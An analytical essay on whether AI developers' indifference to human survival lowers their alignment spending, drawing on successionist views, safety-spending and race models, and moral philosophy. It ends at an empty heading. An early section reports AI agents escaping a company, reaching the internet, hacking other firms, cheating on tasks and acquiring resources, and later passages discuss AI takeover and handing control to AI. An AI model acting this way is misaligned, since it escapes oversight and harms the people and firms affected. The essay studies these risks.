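# Whether indifference to human survival weakens AI developers' investment in alignment

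## What the argument says about AI leaders and alignment spending

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers, or humanity as a whole, intend. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), decide for themselves how much of this work to fund. Some people who build or fund advanced AI have said they would accept AI replacing humanity. Their view, called successionism, is that AI should, or may acceptably, take humanity's place in controlling the future or in existing at all. Critics suspect that leaders who care little whether humanity survives will also spend little on protecting it. Whether they are right depends on what alignment is for and how much one person at the top of a company can change.

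### Alignment and its costs

Engineers train a modern AI model by strengthening whatever behaviour scores well, rather than by writing its goals directly. They then test the model to find out what it has learned, which is sometimes only what happened to score well and not what they wanted. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts a run of failures at OpenAI. In May 2026 AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke loose inside the company and reached the internet, and in July they began hacking other firms. Groups of agents coordinated to cheat on their tasks and to acquire resources.

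Any company would like to avoid that, whatever its leader thinks about humanity. The larger fear is superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans in every capacity. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem* that a superintelligent system would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong ones, and that such a powerful system with the wrong goals would be lethal. They expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Existential safety is work meant to prevent extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. Reliability means that a product does what its customers expect, without errors, scandals or damage. Much alignment research serves both.

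A developer can invest in alignment in three ways. It can fund research, which takes money, skilled staff and computing power that could have gone into more capable models. It can delay a launch, which means losing revenue and perhaps its lead over rivals. And it can heed its safety team when the team advises against something, which is a sacrifice only when the advice is unwelcome. A company may do well in one way and badly in another, for example by funding a lot of research but overruling the researchers whenever it matters. Decisions about launches are already pressing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, quotes a November report by the news site Axios that AI companies are developing models which some employees consider too powerful ever to release.

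### The argument in five steps

1. A leader of a frontier developer gives little or no weight to humanity's survival.
2. Preventing human extinction, or a permanent loss of control to AI, is a main reason for doing the costly parts of alignment work.
3. That leader therefore gains less from the work than a leader who cared about human survival would.
4. The leader has power over the company's budgets and launches.
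5. The company therefore invests less in alignment than it would under the other leader.

The conclusion is that a company spends less on alignment under an indifferent leader than it would with someone else in charge. The argument could therefore be sound even if that leader spent more than anyone else in the industry.

In step 3, the value a leader places on a safety project for preventing extinction is roughly the amount it reduces the chance of extinction, times the weight the leader puts on avoiding extinction. A lower weight reduces that value but not the value of the project's other benefits, such as fewer scandals and customers who stay. If those other benefits made up nine tenths of a project's value, complete indifference to human survival would remove only the remaining tenth, and the project would probably go ahead.

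Some successionists would go further than step 3. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes a definition from Vox according to which successionists think it is wrong to align AI with human values at all, because AIs could become our moral superiors. A leader who believed that would object to alignment work even if it cost nothing.

Other leaders who are indifferent to human survival would still have more reason to value alignment than step 3 allows. The blogger Scott Alexander (2024), in *Should The Future Be Human?*, writes that the kind of AI he would be comfortable leaving the future to will not appear by default, and that making a worthy successor takes the same kind of work as making an AI that humans could trust with the decision. A successionist who agrees with him has a reason to fund that work even if they give human survival no weight. Followers of effective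 accelerationism, or e/acc, which wants developers to advance AI as fast as possible and claims no special allegiance to biological life, have a reason to disagree. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), a founding text by the pseudonymous Beff Jezos, dismisses the fear of "zombie" AI, which is highly intelligent but not conscious, arguing that evolution and thermodynamics will favour conscious minds. If so, a good successor will arrive without alignment spending. Step 3 therefore needs another premise besides indifference, which is that the leader either does not care what sort of AI comes next or expects it to turn out well unaided.

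### Who presses the worry

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, coined the term "successionism". Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, used it to mean expecting machines to cause human extinction within our lifetimes and accepting that outcome. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he thought that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, were comfortable with causing extinction in pursuit of other goals. Landymore, in *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, reports on a later Wall Street Journal essay in which David A. Price called the tech figures who hold this view the "cheerful apocalyptics".

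The fullest recent statement of the argument is *Suicidal Compassion*, an essay published by AI Frontiers in September 2026. It separates accelerationists, who want to maximise intelligence, complexity and energy use, from total utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of wellbeing whoever or whatever experiences it. The essay presents the utilitarians as the greater danger because they have more influence in AI companies and their theory sounds kind. It calls that influence an "insider threat" and suggests that the US government block it once AI can automate more of AI research.

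Yet the essay is less about alignment budgets than about a scenario in which the public votes to keep humans in charge and utilitarians at a company then release AIs that can take control anyway. By the essay's own account, such people also hold leading alignment positions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which makes them unlikely to underfund alignment. AI Frontiers credits Critch with estimates that about 5% of AI professionals accept human extinction for accelerationist reasons and about 10% because AI would be morally superior. If those groups are distinct, the total exceeds the ceiling in his own 2024 essay. All of these figures are one man's estimates for the profession as a whole, so they are weak evidence about any particular chief executive.

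### Four attitudes that look alike from outside

Some people want humanity replaced. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) cites the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who describes humans as a "bootloader", a small program whose only job is to start a bigger one. Critch has met colleagues who think humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive.

An indifferent person would not much mind humanity disappearing if something they judged valuable carried on, but would not try to bring it about. Teslo has overheard people in San Francisco say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place. Critch also counts as indifferent people who have no theory of successors, such as egoists who care more about their own goals than about humanity, and he compares them to tobacco companies. The difference between wanting humanity replaced and being indifferent to its replacement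 matters little to the argument, since leaders of either kind satisfy step 1.

A leader may instead value humanity and accept a high risk of losing it. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* reproduces a 2011 exchange in which an interviewer asked Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, about the probability of human extinction from badly made AI, and he answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes leading researchers who routinely debate odds of catastrophe of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more.

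AI leaders can value humanity and still have a reason to build AI that endangers it. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, sets out a "plan C" that Alexander wants to keep available. The more careful companies build very dangerous AI as fast as they can to gain the longest possible lead, use that lead to make it safe, and release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin rejects the plan and thinks that in practice it amounts to an openly domineering race. The plan does not depend on indifference to human survival, however. A leader who believes that the chance of extinction is 20% if her company gets there first and 30% if a rival does will think that racing gives humanity its best odds. But racing also rules out most delays along the way and shifts computing power from alignment research to capability.

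Other people do not believe in the danger. According to *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen agrees that AI could match all human abilities but expects this to bring a golden age of abundance, and he belongs to a group that worries far more about regulators stifling the technology. Philip Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls AI extinction a story that the industry has imposed. For disbelievers, the product in step 3 is near zero for a different reason, because they see no risk for alignment spending to reduce, however much they care about humanity.

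An outsider cannot tell from a small alignment budget and a hurried launch which of these attitudes a leader holds. The differences should appear when circumstances change. Strong evidence of danger should make a disbeliever more cautious, and a credible agreement among rivals to slow down should do the same for a leader who was racing only because of them. Neither would have much effect on a leader who is indifferent to human survival, unless it also threatened the business.

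It is also unclear whether successionist beliefs lead to neglect of safety or follow from it. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, starts from the discomfort of people who know the arguments about AI risk but still work to speed AI up. In his account, successionism eases this discomfort by presenting humanity's replacement by AI as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Some more common justifications he lists also ease it, such as the claims that the good guys had better get there first and that the risk is not so high. If Kulveit is right, a leader might neglect safety first and adopt the philosophy afterwards. Successionist talk would then go together with low alignment investment without having caused it.

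### Control and experience

The word "successionism" is used for two views. Control successionism is the view that AI should replace humans in steering the future. Experiential successionism is the view that AIs could replace humans as the beings whose experience makes the world matter, so a universe without humans could be as good as this one or better. Someone can hold the first view without the second, wanting AI to govern while humans live on in comfort. That position is currently called "handoverism". Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has rejected handover, but Williams doesn't believe him. Mowshowitz considers Amodei's statement consistent with his earlier ones, but doubts that any of the companies has a workable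 alternative.

The distinction matters a good deal for alignment spending. In a passage that Teslo quotes, Alexander would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. A leader with that plan needs alignment at least as much as one who means to keep humans in charge, because nobody could correct a mistake after the handover. Torres describes another group who would need alignment. They want an aligned superintelligence to help them merge with machines or upload their minds into computers, and many of them object to AIs that would displace humans outright. The argument is strongest against a leader who holds the experiential view and also expects worthwhile successors by default.

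Alignment research aimed at making AI obey its creators might prosper even under leaders who are indifferent to human survival, because they still want a machine that follows orders. Critch points out that an AI can be "aligned" in this sense while its creators don't care about humanity.

### What would confirm or refute each step

Evidence for step 1 has to show what a leader values, and public speeches are a poor guide to that. Private remarks would be better evidence, and a choice that forced the leader to sacrifice either human safety or faster AI would be best. A leader who gave up profit to protect people would be evidence against the step. Silence proves little, because speaking frankly is risky. AI Frontiers recounts that Michael Druggan, then an employee of Elon Musk's xAI, posted accelerationist opinions and shortly afterwards announced that he no longer worked there.

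Internal documents could largely settle whether step 2 is true. It holds if managers justify their alignment projects by the danger of extinction, and fails if they mostly cite customers' complaints and legal exposure, since an indifferent leader worries about those too. The clearest evidence against step 3 would be a successionist who funded alignment generously for the successor's sake, and the clearest evidence for it would be one who cut a project because it would benefit only humans.

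Evidence on step 4 would come from voting shares, boards and who won past disputes over launches. Qureshi, summarising a podcast interview, reports the guest's view that so few people can build frontier AI that their personal beliefs affect decisions for a whole civilisation. That gives the step some support, but people who can build a model don't necessarily control a budget. A board or a staff revolt that forced a reluctant leader to delay a launch would weaken the step, at least for that company.

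An experiment would help most with step 5. It would randomly assign leaders to frontier developers, some indifferent to human survival and some not, hold everything else fixed, and compare what the companies spent, how long they delayed and whose advice they took. Nobody can run this experiment, because there are only a handful of such companies, boards do not choose chief executives at random, and a leader's opinions come with a strategy, investors and staff who chose to work there. The nearest substitute is to compare one company before and after its leader leaves or changes their views, but its rivals, the law and the technology will also have changed in the meantime.

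## Models of how much a developer spends on safety

Economists can compare caring and indifferent leaders by modeling what a leader stands to lose and how much that leader would spend to avoid losing it, then changing only how much the leader cares about humanity. The numbers in the worked example that follows are invented, so they can't be used to predict what a real company would spend. But the example shows which facts would make a leader's indifference matter a great deal and which would make it nearly harmless.

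### One leader's spending decision

Suppose a frontier developer has a chance p₀ of causing human extinction if it spends nothing on safety, and spending s billion dollars cuts this chance to p₀·e^(−s/k). The number k measures how expensive safety is. Each additional k billion dollars divides the remaining risk by about 2.7, so the first billion removes more risk than the tenth.

Extinction would cost the leader personally an amount D, mostly through their own death, and it would cost the rest of humanity H. The leader counts a share w of humanity's loss. Someone who counts all of it has w = 1, and someone who is indifferent to human survival has w = 0. The leader chooses s to make spending plus expected losses as small as possible:

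s + p₀·e^(−s/k)·(D + wH)

Another dollar is worth spending as long as it reduces expected losses by more than a dollar. The best amount is the point where the two are equal:

s = k·ln[p₀(D + wH)/k]

If this comes out negative, the leader spends nothing.

Economists have long modelled accidents this way. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) defined the efficient level of care as the one that minimises the cost of care plus the expected loss. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses a similar exponential curve for AI, but in his model some of the risk remains however much anyone spends.

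With k = 2, p₀ = 0.05, D = 100 and H = 1,900, a leader who counts everyone's loss spends about $7.8 billion on safety, which cuts the chance of extinction from 5% to 0.1%. A leader who is indifferent to others' survival but wants to stay alive spends about $1.8 billion, which cuts it to 2%. A leader who is also indifferent to their own death has D = 0 and spends nothing, so the chance of extinction stays at 5%.

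The safety budget collapses only when a leader is close to complete indifference. A leader who gives humanity half its full weight still spends 6.5 billion dollars, and one who gives it a tenth spends 4.0 billion. Disbelief in the risk can have the same result, since a caring leader who initially put the chance of extinction at 0.1% would spend nothing.

### Research that also serves customers

So far the company gets nothing from safety except a lower chance of extinction. Suppose that it also faces a chance q₀ of an ordinary product failure that would cost it L, and that the same research cuts both risks at the same rate. The best amount becomes

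s = k·ln[(p₀(D + wH) + q₀L)/k]

With q₀ = 0.2 and L = 300, the three leaders spend $8.8 billion, $7.0 billion and $6.8 billion. Indifference now reduces the budget by less than $2 billion, compared with $6 billion before.

That result depends on the assumption that research done for customers is just as good at preventing extinction. The table also covers the cases where it is half as good and where it is useless, so that the leader has to pay for extinction research separately. Each cell gives safety spending in billions of dollars, followed by the remaining chance of extinction.

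| | Caring leader | Indifferent leader | Indifferent leader who accepts their own death |
|---|---|---|---|
| No product losses | 7.8 (0.1%) | 1.8 (2%) | 0 (5%) |
| Customer research fully effective against extinction | 8.8 (0.06%) | 7.0 (0.15%) | 6.8 (0.17%) |
| Customer research half as effective against extinction | 11.9 (0.1%) | 7.3 (0.8%) | 6.8 (0.9%) |
| Customer research no use against extinction | 14.6 (0.1%) | 8.6 (2%) | 6.8 (5%) |

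The indifferent leader spends $6.8 billion on safety whenever product failures are costly, but the remaining chance of extinction ranges from 0.17% to 5%. A company's total safety budget is therefore a poor measure of how well it guards against extinction, unless one also knows what the research is for. Even when the same research reduces both product failures and extinction risk, the indifferent leader spends slightly less than the caring leader, which leaves about two and a half times the risk of extinction.

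How much commercial research overlaps with safety research probably depends on how capable the AI is. An agent that cheats on its tasks annoys customers today, and learning why it cheats may help with more powerful systems. But few customers will pay for a way to check whether a system far smarter than its developers is deceiving them until such a system exists, and by then it may be late to start the research.

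*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models commercial incentives to invest in safety. One company provides a language model to several competing firms. It chooses how much to invest in safety and bargains with each firm over fees. The firms then choose their own safety investments and compete for customers. Accidents such as toxic output or bad legal advice cost the firms money, and safety training reduces them with diminishing returns. The provider and the firms seek only profit, but they still invest in safety. Competition generally leads the firms to invest more than would maximize the industry's profits. The provider may invest too little because it collects only part of the benefit through its fees.

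Frontier developers are in the provider's position when they sell models to other businesses. Tsoy also restricts the analysis to lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks, so it supports only the q₀L part of the formula. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less incentive to invest when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A leader's values matter more when the company bears less of the commercial damage. If the developer in the example bore only a tenth of the product losses, the indifferent leader's budget would fall from 7.0 to 3.4 billion dollars, while the caring leader's would fall only from 8.8 to 7.9 billion.

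### Nobody can sue after extinction

Courts can raise L by making a company pay for harm to other people, but they can't collect more than the company has. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. Shavell calls such a person "judgment proof", and the same applies to firms. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility can't lose more than it owns. It may also spend too little on running the plant safely. When injurers are liable for all the harm they cause, whether or not they were careless, the poorest in Shavell's model take no care, and the others take more care the more they have to lose.

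Extinction is the extreme case because it would leave no victims to sue, no court to hear them and no use for the money. The legal penalty is therefore zero however large the harm, and liability deters a rich company no better than a poor one. Compulsory insurance is one proposed remedy, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insurers would insist on minimum precautions against catastrophe. But an insurer would never have to pay a claim for extinction, so its financial interest is in preventing smaller disasters that leave claimants.

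Markets have a similar weakness. Customers can leave a company after a scandal, but not after extinction. Investors could in principle mark down a dangerous company's shares in advance, but *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) gives a reason to expect them to do this too little. In its model, misaligned AI agents divert resources from the firms that use them, and greater total diversion raises the risk of a loss that hits everyone. Each investor considers their own exposure to that loss but treats its probability as fixed, even though it depends on what all investors do together.

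Law and markets are therefore weakest against extinction, the harm for which a leader's private concern matters most. They can add a great deal to q₀L, but unless the government steps in beforehand, the leader's only incentive to prevent extinction is D + wH, or just D if the leader is indifferent to human survival.

### Leaders would die too

Any estimate of D should account for the developers' own deaths, since an AI that killed everyone would kill them too, and most of them presumably want to live. If wanting to live were enough to make them careful, their views about humanity's replacement would hardly matter.

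Jones calculated how much people should spend on AI safety out of concern for their own lives. US government agencies value an average American's life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. In his baseline, he assumes that the risk of extinction over a decade is 1%, that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk, the value of life and how well spending works. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, although it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce.

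None of this places value on future generations. When Jones adds one future generation the size of the present population, the baseline rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already gives governments reason to spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

These are strong arguments for public spending, but they don't show that a selfish chief executive would spend enough. Jones counts the risk to a whole population, while an executive has only one life to lose. At the standard rate of $10 million per life, that loss is $0.01 billion, so setting D at $100 billion was generous. In the worked example, a leader who cares only about themselves spends nothing unless D exceeds $40 billion, the value of 4,000 lives. At the same rate, the $1,900 billion that the caring leader counts for the rest of humanity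 is the value of only 190,000 lives, so that leader need not be exceptionally altruistic.

Executives spend the company's money, which strengthens the self-preservation reply. Suppose a leader lives on $10 million a year and owns 1% of the company, and so bears only a cent of each dollar it spends. Jones puts the value of an average American's remaining life at about 180 years of consumption, which for this leader would be $1.8 billion. Even if indifferent to human survival, the leader would then have the company spend about $3 billion on safety purely to stay alive, so the company would not neglect existential safety altogether.

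A selfish leader may also want AI to arrive sooner. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that building superintelligence quickly could let an individual live almost forever instead of dying of old age. Jones reports finding in earlier work that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. Someone with a 1% chance of dying each year has about a 5% chance of dying during a five-year delay, before AI can extend their life. For that person, the delay makes sense only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 5 percentage points. Self-preservation is therefore a better reason to fund alignment research than to delay a launch, and it gives a successionist who is willing to die no reason to do either.

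### What rivals do to safety

The spending model has only one developer, but real developers worry that a careful company will lose to a careless one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of that worry, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster.

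A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Beating a rival is worth the enmity multiplied by the chance that the AI is safe. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases it has made disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

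safety = µ / (n × enmity)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. Five such teams raise it to 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger completely. Information makes things worse, which the authors found surprising. If the two teams with an enmity of 1 learn their own skill, or everybody's, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak or has a close rival takes more risks.

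Everyone in this model considers disaster at least as bad as any other outcome. A successionist may not, if the AI that kills humanity goes on to build something the successionist values. Let disaster be worth d, somewhere between 0 and 1, to every team. Lowering safety now costs each team only 1 − d times as much as before, so the formula becomes

safety = µ(1 − d) / (n × enmity)

Fearing disaster less has exactly the same effect as hating one's rivals more. Two teams with µ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5 take every precaution when disaster is worth nothing to them, but run a 50% risk when it is worth half as much as success. Preferring disaster to a rival's victory is equivalent to an enmity above 1, a case that Armstrong and colleagues leave out. With no enmity, even teams that only slightly mind disaster take full precautions, because the only drawback of safety in this model is a lower chance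 of winning.

Competition can also lead teams with good values to neglect safety. When µ is close to zero, skill hardly matters, so a small cut in safety can decide who wins. Teams with any enmity toward their rivals then take almost no precautions, however bad they consider disaster.

#### One reckless leader among several

The formula with d applies when all the teams share the same attitude. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) considers players whose attitudes differ. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The danger depends only on the loosest player, so any more careful player can loosen its restrictions to match and improve its chance of winning without adding risk. All the players end up equally loose,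 at a level that depends only on the preferences of the player most willing to risk catastrophe to win.

If the real race works like this, one indifferent leader could lower safety at every company, and comparing companies wouldn't reveal the effect because the careful ones would have matched the reckless one. Polborn also finds that if a small technological lead is decisive enough, everyone drops all restrictions, even if they fear catastrophe far more than they value winning. He finds that having two competitors can be the most dangerous case, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' earlier model, adding teams usually increases the danger.

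*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of mental tasks. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. In a UChicago Harris article (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

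#### How much concern would slow a race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the delay that competition prevents. In the model, three developers progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. More powerful AI is more dangerous, but slower development gives safety research time to catch up. A catastrophe destroys all three businesses, but the developers don't factor in human deaths, so every leader in the model is in effect indifferent to human survival.

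When these developers race, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If they all followed a rule that maximised their joint profits, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present them as estimates. The size of the gap matters more than the figures themselves. Companies that care only about their business would be very cautious if they could all commit to the same pace.

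The developers race because each counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, while it gains the full benefit of arriving early and a better chance at the commercial prize. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, whereas under the common rule a cut of 0.0025 is enough. Cumulative hazard is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small.

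A small change adds concern for humanity to this model. If every leader valued human survival as much as the company's own commercial stake, avoiding a catastrophe would be worth twice as much and the required cut would halve, to about 0.041. Gan reports a run with a slightly higher requirement, 0.045, in which the prize depends half as strongly on arriving early. In that run the developers take 29 months and the risk falls to 49%. Leaders' values can thus make a large difference even in a race. For concern alone to slow the developers to the pace of the common rule, every leader would have to value human survival at about 32 times the commercial stake. A single careful developer achieves much less than the common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

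In Gan's model, more safety research reduces risk less than delay does. The model normally assigns 5% of each developer's computing power to safety. Forcing all three developers to devote 25% lowers the risk only from 75% to 54%, because they respond by racing faster. The developers never choose this share, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly fixes the rate at which its two racers learn about safety. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms launch and find that the advantage of being first can make them launch too early. The recent race models are more relevant to delayed launches than to research budgets.

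Some rivals might slow down without a common rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, and it would end both firms' profits. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable and they hold back to let safety catch up. In between, either pattern can persist. The model assumes both firms are purely selfish, but Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted society's losses. Concern for humanity therefore matters most when the danger is not high enough to deter a selfish firm from racing.

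*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a rule for when a mutual pause is stable. If a rival has paused, a leader who builds anyway gains W if the AI is safe and loses X if it kills everyone, while a leader who also pauses has a payoff of zero. Pausing is better when the chance of doom exceeds W/(W + X). This threshold is 10% for a leader who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% for one who thinks doom is as bad as winning is good. For a leader who sees no loss in doom, X is zero and the threshold is 100%, so that leader would break the agreement at any risk short of certainty unless somebody enforced it.

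## What different views of AI succession imply for alignment spending

Most successionists would regret some ways that humanity could end and some kinds of AI that could replace it. What they would regret determines which alignment work they have reason to fund.

### When extinction counts as a loss

The philosopher Émile Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and sorts moral views by how they judge each. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. On "equivalence views", nothing else about extinction is bad, so an AI would do no harm if it persuaded everyone by honest argument to stop having children and humanity died out 120 years later. On "further-loss views", the absence of humans afterwards is also a loss, because it rules out future happiness, art and science. On "pro-extinctionist views", a world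 without humans would be better, although most people who hold these views reject killing anyone to bring it about.

Further-loss views treat extinction as the greatest tragedy, yet they are the most compatible with successionism, because many of their supporters define humanity broadly. Torres cites Nick Bostrom, who has used "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth. Under that definition, humanity could survive as a superintelligence that had killed every member of our species. AI Frontiers reports that Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes wrote "x-risk" for threats to Earth-originating intelligent life and "hx-risk" for threats to humans. When a leader promises to prevent existential catastrophe, the public may therefore think the promise covers human survival when it doesn't.

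People who hold any of the three positions can accept replacement by AI, but on different terms. An equivalence theorist accepts it if nobody suffers or dies early, and so has a reason to fund research on preventing a violent takeover but not a slow, voluntary decline. A further-loss theorist with the broad definition accepts it if the successor matters morally, and so has a reason to care what kind of mind the successor has. Most pro-extinctionists accept it only if nobody is killed. Almost all of them have some reason to stop an AI from killing the people alive today, but they differ in how easily other considerations can outweigh that reason.

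### Leaving it to evolution

The computer scientist Richard Sutton and the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote the e/acc principles under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, see AI as the next stage in a long rise of intelligence. Sutton has said, in remarks quoted by AI Frontiers, that people "should not resist succession". He has also said that human extinction would be acceptable if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. Verdon thinks staying anchored to the human form is too restrictive when the aim is more intelligence in the universe.

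This view gives very little reason to fund alignment, because training an AI to share human values would tie it to the human design it is supposed to improve on, and slowing development would only postpone the improvement.

The view depends on two claims, that succession is inevitable and that whichever AI wins will be worth having. Even if succession is inevitable, that doesn't determine which AI succeeds us, and the earliest developers may have a lot of influence over that. Sutton himself says people should prepare for succession, which could include choosing the successor's values.

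The second claim is weaker. Natural selection favours whatever spreads, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects that no law guarantees that greater intelligence brings greater goodness. *Should The Future Be Human?* describes an unconscious AI that turns the galaxy into paperclips. It would do physics, because physics helps it make paperclips, but it would have no art or philosophy, and nobody would be there to enjoy anything. This future might score very well on intelligence and energy use. An accelerationist who is content with it has no use for alignment, but one who finds it disappointing cares about more than fitness and needs some way to avoid that outcome.

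### Maximising total wellbeing

Total utilitarians have a clearer standard, because they judge a successor by how much wellbeing it would add. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, explain why that could favour machines. Digital minds could copy themselves in moments, run on less energy than a human body needs and think thousands of times faster. Their designers could also free them from the boredom and pain that we evolved to feel. Shulman and Bostrom call a being that gets far more wellbeing from the same resources a "super-beneficiary". If such beings existed, a simple utilitarian would have to give them all resources and let humanity perish once humans were no longer useful.

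Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources, rather than all of them, and humans get 0.01%. A total utilitarian would consider that about 99.99% as good as giving the machines everything. Ordinary people might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because the economy would have grown so much that even a tiny share would make them rich.

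The compromise requires a great deal of alignment work. Digital minds would soon outnumber and outpace humans, so the compromise would last only if those minds wanted it to. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that are motivated to uphold it and to build the same motive into later generations. They also want safeguards against minds with extraordinarily bad lives, which matter enormously to a utilitarian. To do either, developers would need precise control over what AIs want and feel.

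#### Barnett's case for indifference

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett concludes that the value of alignment for a total utilitarian is "plausibly approximately neutral". By alignment he means giving AIs human preferences, and he considers two ways this might increase total wellbeing.

Barnett sees little reason to think aligned AIs are more likely to be conscious than unaligned ones. Humans and octopuses are both widely thought to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm, which suggests that consciousness isn't a rare accident. Aligned and unaligned models would also learn from much the same human data. An AI with a goal as odd as making paperclips might enjoy achieving it, much as people enjoy owning luxury watches.

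Few humans want to fill the universe with happy minds, so aligned AIs may be no more eager to do it than unaligned ones. Barnett expects people to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families, and points out that many would rather preserve wild land than cover it with data centres full of conscious AIs. An unaligned AI might not share that preference and might produce more wellbeing.

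Barnett applies the same reasoning to delay. Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, often argue that even a tiny reduction in existential risk justifies postponing new technology. That argument works for an asteroid, which would leave no civilisation behind. An AI that killed us would probably build its own, so the argument needs a further premise, that the AI's civilisation would be worth much less than ours. Barnett thinks most advocates of delay haven't defended this premise and are really motivated by loyalty to the human species. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that equal value is also a strong claim and that he hadn't supported it either. He answered that the AI's civilisation could be worth more or less than ours and that people should suspend judgement.

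Someone who suspends judgement still has a reason to keep spending, however. Suppose that a future run by default AIs is equally likely to be worth nothing or twice as much as one guided by humans. The two futures have the same average value, so a utilitarian choosing blindly would be indifferent between them. Research that revealed the truth before launch would let the utilitarian choose the better future in either case, which would raise the average by half. Such research is worth more when the value of the default is more uncertain.

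A commenter on Barnett's essay similarly argued that alignment keeps options open because humans could still hand control to AIs later. Barnett replied that this privileges human values, and another commenter agreed that the option has value only if the people in charge would choose as a utilitarian would. That is a serious problem for a utilitarian who expects voters to decide, but much less so for one who runs the company and expects to make the choice personally.

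Barnett's *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* distinguishes alignment, meaning making AIs do what people want, from making AI development ethical. A utilitarian leader may see no point in giving an AI the average person's preferences but still spend heavily to give it utilitarian ones. The techniques might be largely the same. So even if Barnett is right about human preferences, a company led by a utilitarian wouldn't necessarily have a small alignment budget.

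#### What a bad successor would cost

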